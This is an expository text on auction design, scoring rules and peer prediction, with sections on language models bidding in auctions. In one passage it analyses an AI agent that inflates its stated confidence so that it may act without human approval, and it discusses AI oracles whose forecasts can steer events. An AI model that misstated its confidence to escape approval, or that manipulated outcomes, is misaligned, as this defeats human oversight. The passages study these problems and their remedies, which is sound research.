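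| Change | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Watching a clock after submitting a sealed bid | about 50% |
| Deciding live on the clock | 12% |
| Seeing when rivals leave | almost 40% |

The 12% was not statistically significant, so the one change that matters in Li's theory had little detectable effect. The theory did better in the first rounds, where people bid far too low in every format but less so when they decided live. They may have done better live because live auctions were more familiar. When the experimenters changed the rules so that no format was familiar, live decisions gave no advantage even at the start. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people learn from feedback that honesty is dominant and don't see it beforehand, even when it is obvious in Li's sense.

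Another explanation, from Zhang (2026) in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, is that a clock leads people to compare bids that are close together. Suppose that bids must be in whole dollars, a tie means no sale, and a bidder values the object at $3.50. Her best bid is $4. To see that $4 is better than $7, she has to consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, but to see that it is better than $5, she has to consider only a rival bid of $4. With a clock, she decides only whether to go one step further, which is this easier comparison, and watching a clock run may suggest the same comparison. Zhang acknowledges that learning from feedback could also explain the benefit of watching.

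Zhang also uses chess to show that Li's condition leaves out the difficulty of finding a strategy. If White has a strategy that always wins, that strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other move can lead to anything better. Chess is still hard for people to play.

### Language models as bidders

Researchers have also tested language models in these auctions. Each model is given its "value" in a prompt that tells it to maximise profit, so the experiments test whether it can work out the best bid for a given goal. Shah and colleagues ran auctions with three bidders and values between $0 and $49. Most of the models that made errors bid too low, unlike people. Underbids made up about 81% of GPT-4o's errors and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, but Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too high in about two-thirds of its errors. GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers,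 bid almost exactly its value.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared sealed bids with a clock for four older models. Their average bids differed from value by these amounts:

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The clock didn't show when rivals dropped out, so seeing them do so cannot explain the improvement. The models also had no earlier auctions to learn from, so their gains fit Li's theory better than the Berlin results do.

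Before each bid, the models wrote a short plan, and the most common plan for sealed bids was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. This plan makes sense only if the winner pays their own bid. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

Zhu and colleagues also tried adding explanations to the instructions. When they told the models that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. When they described what happens after a winning and a losing bid, it fell to $1.29. Each drop was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the twenty wording changes they tested. Asking the models to think about the worst case changed what they wrote but didn't improve their bids overall.

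GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 3 cents under the standard instructions, and they often gave the textbook proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. But when the instructions described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. Claude Sonnet 5 often derived the bidding rule for a first-price auction instead, which is to bid two-thirds of one's value when there are three bidders. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini kept bidding their values.

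### Why sellers avoid the format

In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990) suggested that sealed second-price auctions were rare because bidders feared cheating and were reluctant to reveal what the object was worth to them. Bidders' mistakes don't obviously explain why a seller would avoid the format, since overbidding raises the price.

After a firm wins a contract, it may have to negotiate with suppliers and unions, who can infer from its bid how much it can afford. Suppose a firm values a contract at $100 and the runner-up bids $60. If the bids become public and the firm's suppliers can extract half of the difference between its bid and the price, a firm that bids its full $100 loses $20 of its $40 gain. If it had bid $70, it would still have won at $60, but the suppliers would have extracted only $5, leaving it with $35. Truthful bidding is no longer optimal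 because the bid also affects the later negotiations. In an ascending clock auction, the price stops at $60 when the runner-up leaves, so nobody learns how much more the winner would have paid.

Bidders fear that the seller will invent a second-highest bid to raise the price, which Vickrey had hoped to prevent by having a third party certify the bids. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) repeats a stamp dealer's story about charging a customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. The customer could not have detected this without seeing the other bids, since the two highest bids might really have been almost equal.

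Bidders who suspect the seller of cheating lower their bids, which can hurt even an honest seller, who receives only the second-highest of those lowered bids. Rothkopf and Harstad (1995), in *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions*, found that in their model of a single auction, an honest seller would not choose the second-price format. In their model of repeated auctions, a seller whom bidders trust, but who cheats whenever it is profitable, eventually loses that trust.

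Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li formalised this problem in 2020. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) summarises their definition of a *credible* auction as one in which a seller who wants the most revenue has no incentive to lie about what the other bidders are doing. Unlike the sealed second-price auction, the first-price auction is credible, because the winner pays her own bid and the seller can't raise the price by inventing another bid.

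An ascending auction can be credible because the seller doesn't know how high the last bidder will go. Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the object is worth nothing to the seller, and the second-last bidder leaves at $60. The seller could sell at $60 or pretend that a rival is still bidding until the price reaches $70. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $100, so she will stay until $70 with probability 3/4. The bluff earns $52.50 on average, which is less than the certain $60. With sealed bids, the seller would see her bid of, say, $90 and could charge $89 without risk.

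If the second-last bidder left at $30, the seller would gain by bluffing, since pushing the price to $50 would bring in about $36 on average. The seller can remove this temptation by announcing Myerson's revenue-maximising reserve price of $50. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) reports Akbarpour and Li's proof that, for a single item, the ascending auction is the only revenue-maximising auction that is both credible and strategy-proof. A seller who wants to collect all the bids in a single sealed round therefore has to give up either credibility or strategy-proofness.

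The result changes if the seller has other ways to cheat or knows more than the bidders. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers sellers with private information who can manipulate the timing of the auction or its reserve price while it runs. When such a seller tries to maximize revenue, the first-price auction is no longer credible, and neither is the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. The ascending auction can still be credible.

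### Low revenue when several items are for sale

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG) has further problems when several items are for sale. Ausubel and Milgrom wrote in 2006 that practical applications of Vickrey's design were "rare at best", and the reasons they emphasised included low revenue and collusion.

Suppose a government is selling two radio licences, one for the east of a country and one for the west. A national company would pay $100 for the pair but nothing for only one. An eastern company would pay $110 for the eastern licence, and a western company would pay $110 for the western one. VCG gives each regional company its licence and charges it the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. Without the eastern company, the best option would be to give the western company its licence, for a total value of $110. The western company gets the same $110 when the eastern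 company takes part, so the eastern company pays nothing. The western company also pays nothing, by the same calculation.

The government gives both licences away although the national company offered $100 for them. If the western company had not entered, the eastern company would have paid $100. The extra bidder therefore reduced revenue from $100 to zero, which cannot happen when honest bidders compete for a single item under the second-price rule.

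The regional companies can also collude, as the two neighbours who wanted the same playground site could. If each values its licence at only $30 but claims $110, both win and pay nothing, although the national company should have won. A company can't gain by lying alone. If only the eastern company lies, both regional companies still win, but the eastern one pays $70 for a licence worth $30 to it.

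A single bidder can use the same trick by entering under two names. If a company that values the pair at $60 registers as two bidders, each claiming to value one licence at $110, it gets both licences for free. Honesty is a dominant strategy only if each participant has to bid under one identity, which an online seller may find hard to enforce.

### The advertising exchanges

Online advertising was one of the largest uses of the second-price auction. Exchanges auction the ad space on a web page while the page loads, and for years most of them charged the winner the second-highest bid. Several large exchanges switched to first-price auctions in 2017 and 2018. Google announced in March 2019 that its exchange, Google Ad Manager, would do the same, and it completed the change that September. Google said that a single first-price auction would make the market simpler and more transparent. The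 change did not apply to the auctions for ads on Google's search pages.

Like the stamp dealer's customer, advertisers on an exchange see the price but usually cannot check whether another bidder offered it. In a first-price auction, an advertiser who bids $5 and wins knows the price should be $5.

Publishers had also started to offer the same space to several exchanges at once and accept the highest price, a practice called *header bidding*. With second-price auctions, the highest bidder can then lose. Suppose one exchange receives bids of $10 and $4 and another receives bids of $6 and $5. Each exchange offers the publisher the second-highest bid it received, so the first offers $4 and the second offers $5. The advertiser who bid $6 gets the space, although another was willing to pay $10. If both exchanges use first-price auctions, they offer $10 and $6, and the publisher can compare the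 highest bids directly.

In return, advertisers had to give up the simple strategy of bidding their full value, and many now use software that estimates the lowest bid likely to win.

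## How can payment make someone report an honest probability?

A payment can elicit a forecaster's true belief about the chance of rain tomorrow only if it depends on whether it rains. A *scoring rule* is a formula that sets the payment from the stated probability and the outcome. It is *proper* if the forecaster's expected payment is highest when she states her true belief, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability lowers her expected payment.

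The most obvious formula is not proper. Let p be the forecaster's belief that it will rain and q the probability she states, and suppose she gets $q if it rains and $(1 − q) if it doesn't. Her expected payment is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

Her average payment is a straight line in q, so her best report is at one end of the range. If she believes the probability is 0.7, reporting that honestly earns her 58 cents on average, while reporting 1 earns her 70 cents. She does best by reporting 1 whenever her belief is above one half and 0 whenever it is below.

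### The quadratic and logarithmic scores

The *quadratic score* subtracts the squared error instead. The forecaster gets 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it stays dry. It is also called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who wrote about checking weather forecasts in 1950. Her expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the weather is, and she cannot change it. Misreporting p as q therefore lowers her average payment by exactly (p − q)². If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7 but reports 0.9, she gets 0.99 when it rains and 0.19 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.75. If she reported 0.7, she would average 0.79, which is 0.04 more.

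The random-price procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak leads to the same penalty. An experimenter draws a number z uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives the subject either $1 if it rains or a lottery ticket that wins $1 with probability z, whichever is better according to her stated probability. If she believes 0.7 but says 0.9, she gets the worse option whenever z falls between 0.7 and 0.9. This happens 20% of the time and costs her 10 cents on average when it does, so her expected loss is 2 cents, or half of (p − q)².

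Under the *logarithmic score*, the forecaster gets ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, usually on top of a fixed fee, since both numbers are negative or zero. The derivative of her expected score is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Honesty is again the best report, but confident errors cost far more:

| Stated probability of rain | Quadratic penalty if it stays dry | Logarithmic penalty if it stays dry |
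|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.99 but reports 1 loses only 0.0001 on average under the quadratic score, while her expected loss under the logarithmic score is infinite. The logarithmic score is therefore better at distinguishing a risk of one in a hundred from a risk of one in a thousand. But an experimenter can't collect an unlimited debt, so using the logarithmic score for real payments requires forbidding reports very close to 0 and 1.

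With either score, honesty is optimal whatever anyone else reports. It remains optimal if the designer checks only some of the forecasts, because a constant chance of being checked multiplies every expected payment by the same number. Lehmann gives the example of asking experts whether ten studies would replicate when researchers may repeat only one.

### Why every proper score comes from a convex function

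The quadratic and logarithmic scores belong to the large family of proper scores, which John McCarthy described in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. Each score in the family corresponds to a convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards.

A forecaster who reports q earns one amount if it rains and another if it doesn't. For a fixed q, her expected payment is therefore a straight line when plotted against p, the probability she assigns to rain. Each possible report gives a different line. If the score is proper, reporting honestly puts her on the highest line at her own p. The highest points of a set of straight lines form a convex curve, which we call G(p).

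We can also start from any smooth convex curve G and build a proper score by paying

G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if it rains, and G(q) − qG′(q) if it doesn't.

The expected payment is then G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). This is the height, at p, of the tangent to the curve at q. Tangents to a convex curve never rise above it, so the forecaster's expected payment is at most G(p), which she gets by reporting p. Reporting q instead lowers her expected payment by the gap between the curve and the tangent at p. For the quadratic score, G(p) is 1 − p(1 − p) and the gap is (p − q)². For the logarithmic score, G(p) is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

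The same picture shows why the first formula failed. All its lines cross at p = 1/2, and the highest points form a V made up of parts of the lines for q = 0 and q = 1. The line for every other report lies below the V except at the crossing.

A designer can choose where the curve bends most, which is where small errors in the report reduce the expected payment most. The quadratic curve bends equally everywhere, while the logarithmic curve bends about 25 times as sharply at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.5.

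*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves that the same result covers auctions. If a bidder with value v reports b, she wins with probability x(b) and pays p(b) on average, so her utility is v·x(b) − p(b), which is a straight line in v for each fixed b. When honesty is optimal, her utility at each value is the highest of these lines. It is therefore convex in her value, and its slope is her chance of winning. The slope of a convex curve never falls, which is Myerson's condition that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning.

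In the earlier example, a bid of $50 won the object with probability 0.4 and a bid of $80 won it for certain. An honest bidder's utility is zero if they value the object at up to $50. It rises by 40 cents for each extra dollar of value between $50 and $80, and by one dollar for each extra dollar above $80.

For a forecaster, the slope is how much more she gets if it rains than if it doesn't. Under the quadratic score this is 2q − 1, so a report of 0.5 pays the same in both cases and a report of 0.9 pays 80 cents more if it rains. Raising her forecast gives her a larger bet on rain, much as raising a bid gives a buyer a larger chance of winning the object. A strictly proper score has a utility curve that bends everywhere, so any false report lowers her expected payment. In a second-price auction with fixed rival bids, the curve bends only at the highest rival bid, which is why many false bids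 cost the buyer nothing.

Frongillo and Kash also found that knowing people think only in whole percentages does not give a designer any new scoring rules. They found, too, that no score can elicit the narrowest range that a forecaster thinks has, say, a 90% chance of containing tomorrow's temperature.

### A forecaster with an outside stake

These proofs assume that the forecaster cares only about her score. Suppose instead that she also gains b for each unit by which she raises her report, and that the designer multiplies the quadratic score by k. Apart from terms she cannot change, her expected gain is

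bq − k(p − q)².

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives b + 2k(p − q) = 0, so her best report is

q = p + b/(2k),

or 1 if this is more than 1. Some exaggeration always pays, because the outside gain grows in proportion to the lie while the penalty for a small lie grows only with its square.

Suppose an analyst's department gets a larger budget if she is optimistic about a project, and each percentage point she adds to her forecast is worth $10 to her. Then b is $1,000. If k is $5,000, she does best by overstating the probability by 0.1, which gains her $100 and costs her $50 in expected score. To reduce the exaggeration to 0.01, the firm has to raise k to $50,000. The exaggeration depends on the size of the reward relative to the outside stake, so making it ten times smaller requires a reward ten times as large.

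The firm can pay the analyst less without changing her incentives by subtracting a flat $37,500 from the larger score. If she honestly reports a belief of 0.6, her average payment falls from $38,000 to $500, but she owes the firm $5,500 whenever the project fails, which she may be unable or unwilling to pay. Checking forecasts only occasionally doesn't save money here. If the firm checks one forecast in ten, k is in effect a tenth as large and the exaggeration is ten times as great.

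If the firm knew b, it could subtract b/(2k) from her report, as long as the report was below 1. Usually it doesn't know b, and the stake is often not proportional to the report. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analysed an AI agent that states its confidence in an action and may proceed without human approval if the number is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, acting alone is worth 4 points to the agent, and k is 100 points. If the agent's true confidence is p, claiming 0.9 lowers its expected score by 100(0.9 − p)² points, which is less than 4 for any p between 0.7 and 0.9. All agents in that range therefore gain by claiming 0.9, and the supervisor can't tell them apart. Lovén and colleagues proved that a strictly proper score stops being strictly proper whenever approval depends at all on the stated confidence.

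Exaggeration is also hard to detect from outcomes. In their analysis, the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so an exaggeration one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many observations to detect.

### Forecasts that change a decision

A forecaster can gain an outside stake simply because somebody acts on her forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains this with numbers from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which we can apply to a firm choosing between two advertising campaigns. An expert believes the first has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. The firm will run whichever campaign she rates higher and pay her the logarithmic score for her forecast about that campaign.

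If she is honest, the firm runs the first campaign and her expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If she says that the first has only a 20% chance of success, the firm runs the second, and her honest forecast of 25% for that campaign gives her an expected score of −0.56. She prefers the worse campaign because its result is easier to predict. The firm never runs the first campaign, so it doesn't find out that she lied.

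Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single expert leads him to the action he would really prefer.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision-maker choose at random, giving every action some chance, and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. If the firm runs the lower-rated campaign 1% of the time, it multiplies the expert's score by 100 when it does. The probabilities cancel in her expected score, so she cannot gain by influencing the choice. But the firm has to be willing to run a campaign it expects to fail, and a hospital could hardly use this method with a treatment it expects to kill the patient.

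Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer suggested in 2020 that the expert choose the action and receive a share of the benefit. This works if the firm wants only profit. Hudson objects that decision-makers often cannot specify the value of every outcome and may want the probabilities for other purposes.

Hudson's own solution is to ask at least two experts and pay each one her score minus the others' average score. An expert then gains nothing by steering the firm towards a predictable campaign, because doing so raises the others' scores too. In the example, suppose the firm believes the more favourable of two forecasts for each campaign. If both experts say 20% for the first campaign, the firm runs the second and both get zero. Either expert could then say 50% instead, so that the firm runs the first campaign and she earns 0.22 at the other's expense. The false reports are therefore not an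 equilibrium, but honest ones are.

The guarantee is weaker than with an ordinary proper score, because honesty is now an equilibrium and not a dominant strategy. The proof also assumes that all the experts know the same true probabilities. Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. With ordinary scoring, the networks learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and the decision-maker's benefit soon stopped rising. With competitive scoring, the benefit kept rising and the forecasts became more accurate across all the actions.

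### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also affect the event directly. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a forecaster publishes that figure, but is certain to fail if she publishes 100%, because depositors will rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be correct once published. Her expected quadratic penalty is 0.09 for the first and zero for the second, so she minimizes it by publishing 100%, which causes the bank to fail. Hudson notes that a strictly proper score gives a forecaster who can influence events a reason to make them more predictable.

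Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy for AI systems that only answer questions. With a small probability, the designers hide the forecast from everyone and have an automatic process score it once the outcome is known. They never score forecasts that people read, so the best report is the probability that the event would have if nobody saw the forecast, perhaps 10% for the bank.

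The resulting forecasts may be wrong when people do read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits rose if investors saw an optimistic forecast. A company that would earn 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. A public prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the network never learned to make it because it received feedback only on forecasts hidden from investors. Its error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but stayed above zero on the published ones.

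This kind of error is desirable in a warning. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks hope the answer will help them prove it wrong. They can use a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it to learn what they need to prevent. The method still requires someone to observe the outcome when the forecast is hidden. For example, doctors must sometimes try a medical treatment without seeing the forecast for the method to predict whether the treatment works. UK AISI lists as an open question what designers should reward when a stated probability changes the event.

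### Risk aversion and payment in lottery chances

Even a forecaster with no stake and no influence may report a probability closer to 0.5 than she believes if she dislikes risk. Under the quadratic score, a report of 0.5 earns 75 cents whether or not it rains, while the payment for a more extreme report depends on the weather. If her utility is the square root of the money she receives and she believes the probability of rain is 0.8, her best report is about 0.74.

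Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui removed this incentive in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) by making the score a chance of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster wins if her squared error is smaller than a random number between 0 and 1. She therefore wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it doesn't, and her overall chance is

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

She either wins the prize or doesn't, so her attitude to risk no longer matters. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize does best by being honest. The rule quickly became popular among experimental economists.

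Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people are honest under it. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer would choose a red urn over a blue one, for example 8 in 10. The students then had to state that probability, with an $8 prize at stake. They did this ten times, and each time made two further guesses after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. Because the students already knew the answer to the first question, any other number was a false report.

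The experimenters told all the students that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. What differed between groups of about 60 students was how much else they knew about the payments:

| What students knew about the payments | False reports, all cases | When the probability was 50% | When it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
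| Exact chances and a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the exact incentives were almost twice as likely to give a false report as those who saw none, and their false reports tended to shift towards 50%. In another group, where students learned their chances of winning only after each round, the rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

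The numbers students saw help explain this. If the true probability of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. Because red is four times as likely as blue, this lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83% and costs the student 8 cents on average, even though giving up 5 points to gain 15 looks like a good trade. Some students wrote that they stayed near 50% because it guaranteed them a 75% chance of winning.

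Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, since students' attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports. Danz and colleagues estimate that about 38% of false reports away from 50% came from the task itself, such as confusion about the question, and 25% from failing to combine the two chances. They attribute the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives; students may have wanted a decent chance whichever urn came up. When they offered 162 people the same pairs of chances as plain lotteries, without asking for a probability, most still didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance.

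Errors of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men were more confident than women of winning a contest at adding numbers. When participants were not given details of the incentives, women put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well. When participants were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

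*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre, but did not test new subjects. Danz and colleagues found a similar effect with the ordinary quadratic score, where false reports away from 50% rose from 25.6% to 39.2% when subjects saw the incentives. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared methods online and found that incentive-compatible ones did not always produce better data than simply asking.

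Payment can still be useful despite these results. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which incentive-compatible payments worked better than other payments, which worked better than none. Their own comparison changed what people knew about the payments but kept the payments the same. Still, hiding the incentives is an odd way to use a rule meant to make honesty profitable. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise answers with clearer rewards. For example, an experimenter can ask which outcome is most likely and pay only if it occurs, or ask whether a probability is above 30% if that is all she needs to know.

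## How can answers be rewarded when no one can check them?

When a website asks buyers whether they liked a product, no later event will show whether an answer was honest, so the website has no outcome to use in a scoring rule. But people who bought the same product tend to have had similar experiences, so the website can compare their answers with each other instead. The simplest method is *output agreement*, in which the website pays two people if they give the same answer.

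Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game, the ESP Game, on this idea in 2004. Two strangers see the same image and score points when both type the same word for it. Waggoner and Chen reported in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013) that the game had produced labels for more than 100 million images.

However, players score by guessing what the other person will type. In Lehmann's example, a player recognises an Iberian lynx but expects her partner not to know the species. She does better by typing "lynx", so the game never collects the more precise label.

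Rare knowledge can disappear even when it settles the question. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, two players each get $1 if they give the same answer about whether a hidden shape is a star or a triangle. There are three possible situations:

| Situation | Probability | Shape | Player 1 knows | Player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Star | It is A | It is A or B |
| B | 35% | Triangle | It is B or C | It is A or B |
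| C | 25% | Triangle | It is B or C | It is C |

Player 1 always knows the shape. If player 2 honestly names the shape he thinks more likely, he says "star" in situations A and B. When player 1 knows the situation is B or C, she is certain the shape is a triangle. But B has a 58% chance, so she expects player 2 to say "star" and says it too. Player 1 therefore says "star" in every situation, and player 2's best reply is to do the same, so nobody learns anything from their answers.

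Waggoner and Chen proved that output agreement can elicit the best answer according to the players' *common knowledge*, meaning what they all know, all know that they all know, and so on. Common knowledge is enough to label ordinary photographs, but it excludes anything that only one person knows.

### Paying for an implied forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction, a way to reward unusual answers, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They were thinking of sites such as eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If the site paid her for agreeing with that buyer, she would hide her bad experience. Under peer prediction, the site instead converts her report into a forecast of another buyer's report and pays her according to how accurate that forecast is.

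Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer's experience is positive with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad, so 65% of experiences are positive overall. A buyer with a positive experience thinks the product is probably good, and by Bayes' rule the chance that another buyer's experience was also positive is 0.71. After a negative experience, the chance that another buyer's experience was positive is 0.54.

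The website knows these probabilities and does the calculation for her. If she reports a positive experience, it enters a forecast of 0.71 on her behalf, and if she reports a negative one, it enters 0.54. It then looks at another buyer's report and pays her the logarithmic score:

| Her report | Score if the other buyer reports "positive" | Score if the other buyer reports "negative" |
|---|---|---|
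| Positive | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Negative | −0.62 | −0.77 |

If the other buyer is honest, a buyer with a positive experience expects 0.71 × (−0.34) + 0.29 × (−1.24) = −0.60 from honesty and −0.67 from lying. A buyer with a negative experience expects −0.69 from honesty and −0.76 from lying. She would have lied under output agreement because the other buyer's experience was more likely positive than negative. Here she does better by reporting "negative", which is a small bet on the other buyer's report, because she isn't confident enough to want the large bet that comes with reporting "positive".

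The general proof assumes that the other buyer is honest. His report is then an event that can be forecast, like tomorrow's rain. With a strictly proper score, the buyer being scored expects to do best when the forecast matches his belief, and an honest report produces exactly that forecast. If different experiences lead to different forecasts, any lie lowers his expected score, so honesty is a strict equilibrium.

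The website can add a fixed fee so that nobody has to pay, and it can multiply the scores to make testing worth the effort. A buyer who reports "positive" without testing the product scores −0.656 on average, while one who tests it and reports honestly scores −0.632. The difference is 0.024 points, so if she values the effort of testing at $1, each point has to be worth about $42.

The website also has to know what the buyers believed beforehand. Suppose a buyer had read so much praise that she was 90% sure the product was good. Even after a negative experience, she thinks there is a 0.73 probability that another buyer's was positive. With the payments in the table, reporting "positive" earns her more on average whenever this probability is above 0.63, so she lies. Zhang (2013), in *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum*, points out that someone asking a question for the first time often doesn't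 know how people's observations are related.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If every buyer always says "positive", each gets −0.34, and one who switched to "negative" would get −0.62, so nobody has a reason to change. Everyone also does better than under honesty, which averages −0.63. Participants in a 2014 experiment found such equilibria after a few rounds of play.

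An equilibrium is *uninformative* if reports do not depend on what participants observed. Waggoner and Chen proved that every mechanism of this kind with a finite number of possible reports has one. If all participants ignore their observations, they are playing an ordinary game in which each person picks a report and gets a payment, and John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. When the others play that equilibrium, a participant can't use her observation to better predict their reports, so she can't earn more by using it.

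A designer might hope to avoid the problem by making honesty a dominant strategy, as a proper scoring rule does when the outcome is known. But without verification, only payments that give no reason to be honest can do this. Write u(r, s) for a buyer's payment when she reports r and the others report s. Honesty is dominant for a buyer with a positive experience only if

u(positive, s) ≥ u(negative, s) for every s,

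and for a buyer with a negative experience only if

u(negative, s) ≥ u(positive, s) for every s.

Both conditions hold only if the two payments are always equal. Auctions escape this argument because a bidder's utility also depends on her value.

Honesty can still be an equilibrium, but not for every group. Suppose only one participant can tell whether a painting is a forgery. The others' reports are then unrelated to what she knows, so whichever report pays her best when the painting is genuine also pays her best when it is forged. Waggoner and Chen used this kind of example to prove that no mechanism can make honesty strictly optimal for all groups unless the payments are adjusted to what the group knows. Designers therefore have to assume that participants' observations are related.

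A designer who doesn't know how often each observation occurs also can't distinguish honest answers from answers that everyone has relabelled. If all buyers say "negative" after a positive experience and "positive" after a negative one, their reports look exactly like honest reports about products with the opposite probabilities, so they earn the same payments. Honesty therefore can't always pay strictly more than this swap. If it did, honest buyers of the original products would earn more than swapping buyers of them, and so more than honest buyers of the opposite products. By the same reasoning, honest buyers of the opposite products would earn more than honest buyers of the original ones, which is a contradiction.

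Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck stated this limit in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). Swapping answers is a less serious problem than everyone saying "positive", because swapped answers take as much effort as honest ones and contain the same information. Somebody who knows the right answers to a few questions can work out how the answers were swapped and translate the rest back.

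### Comparing answers across several tasks

A mechanism can remove the reward for uniform answers by asking each person several questions. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes one that pays people for agreeing about the same task but subtracts an amount based on how often they would agree regardless of the task. In a simple version, a buyer gains a point if her report on a product matches another buyer's report on it, and loses a point if it matches that buyer's report on a different product.

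Suppose the buyers rate several products with the same probabilities as before. Two honest buyers both report "positive" about the same product 46.25% of the time and both report "negative" 16.25% of the time, so they agree 62.5% of the time. Their reports on different products agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time. Honesty therefore earns them 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08 points on average. If both always say "positive", their reports always agree, whether on the same product or different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. They also average 0 if they report by tossing coins.

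We can also check that a single buyer does best by being honest if the other buyer is:

| Her experience | Report | Chance of a match on the same product | Chance of a match on another product | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.54 | 0.65 | −0.11 |

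A negative experience makes another negative report more likely than usual, though still less likely than a positive one. The subtraction makes the payment depend on this change in likelihood, not on which answer is more common. The website doesn't need to know any probabilities in advance, because it can learn how common each answer is from the reports on other products.

This works if there are two possible answers and people's observations agree more often than they would by chance. The tasks also have to be alike beforehand and independent of each other, and each person has to use the same strategy on all of them. The same-strategy condition matters because buyers could otherwise agree to say "positive" about even-numbered products and "negative" about the rest. Their answers would always match on the same product but only about half the time on different products, so they would earn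 about 0.5.

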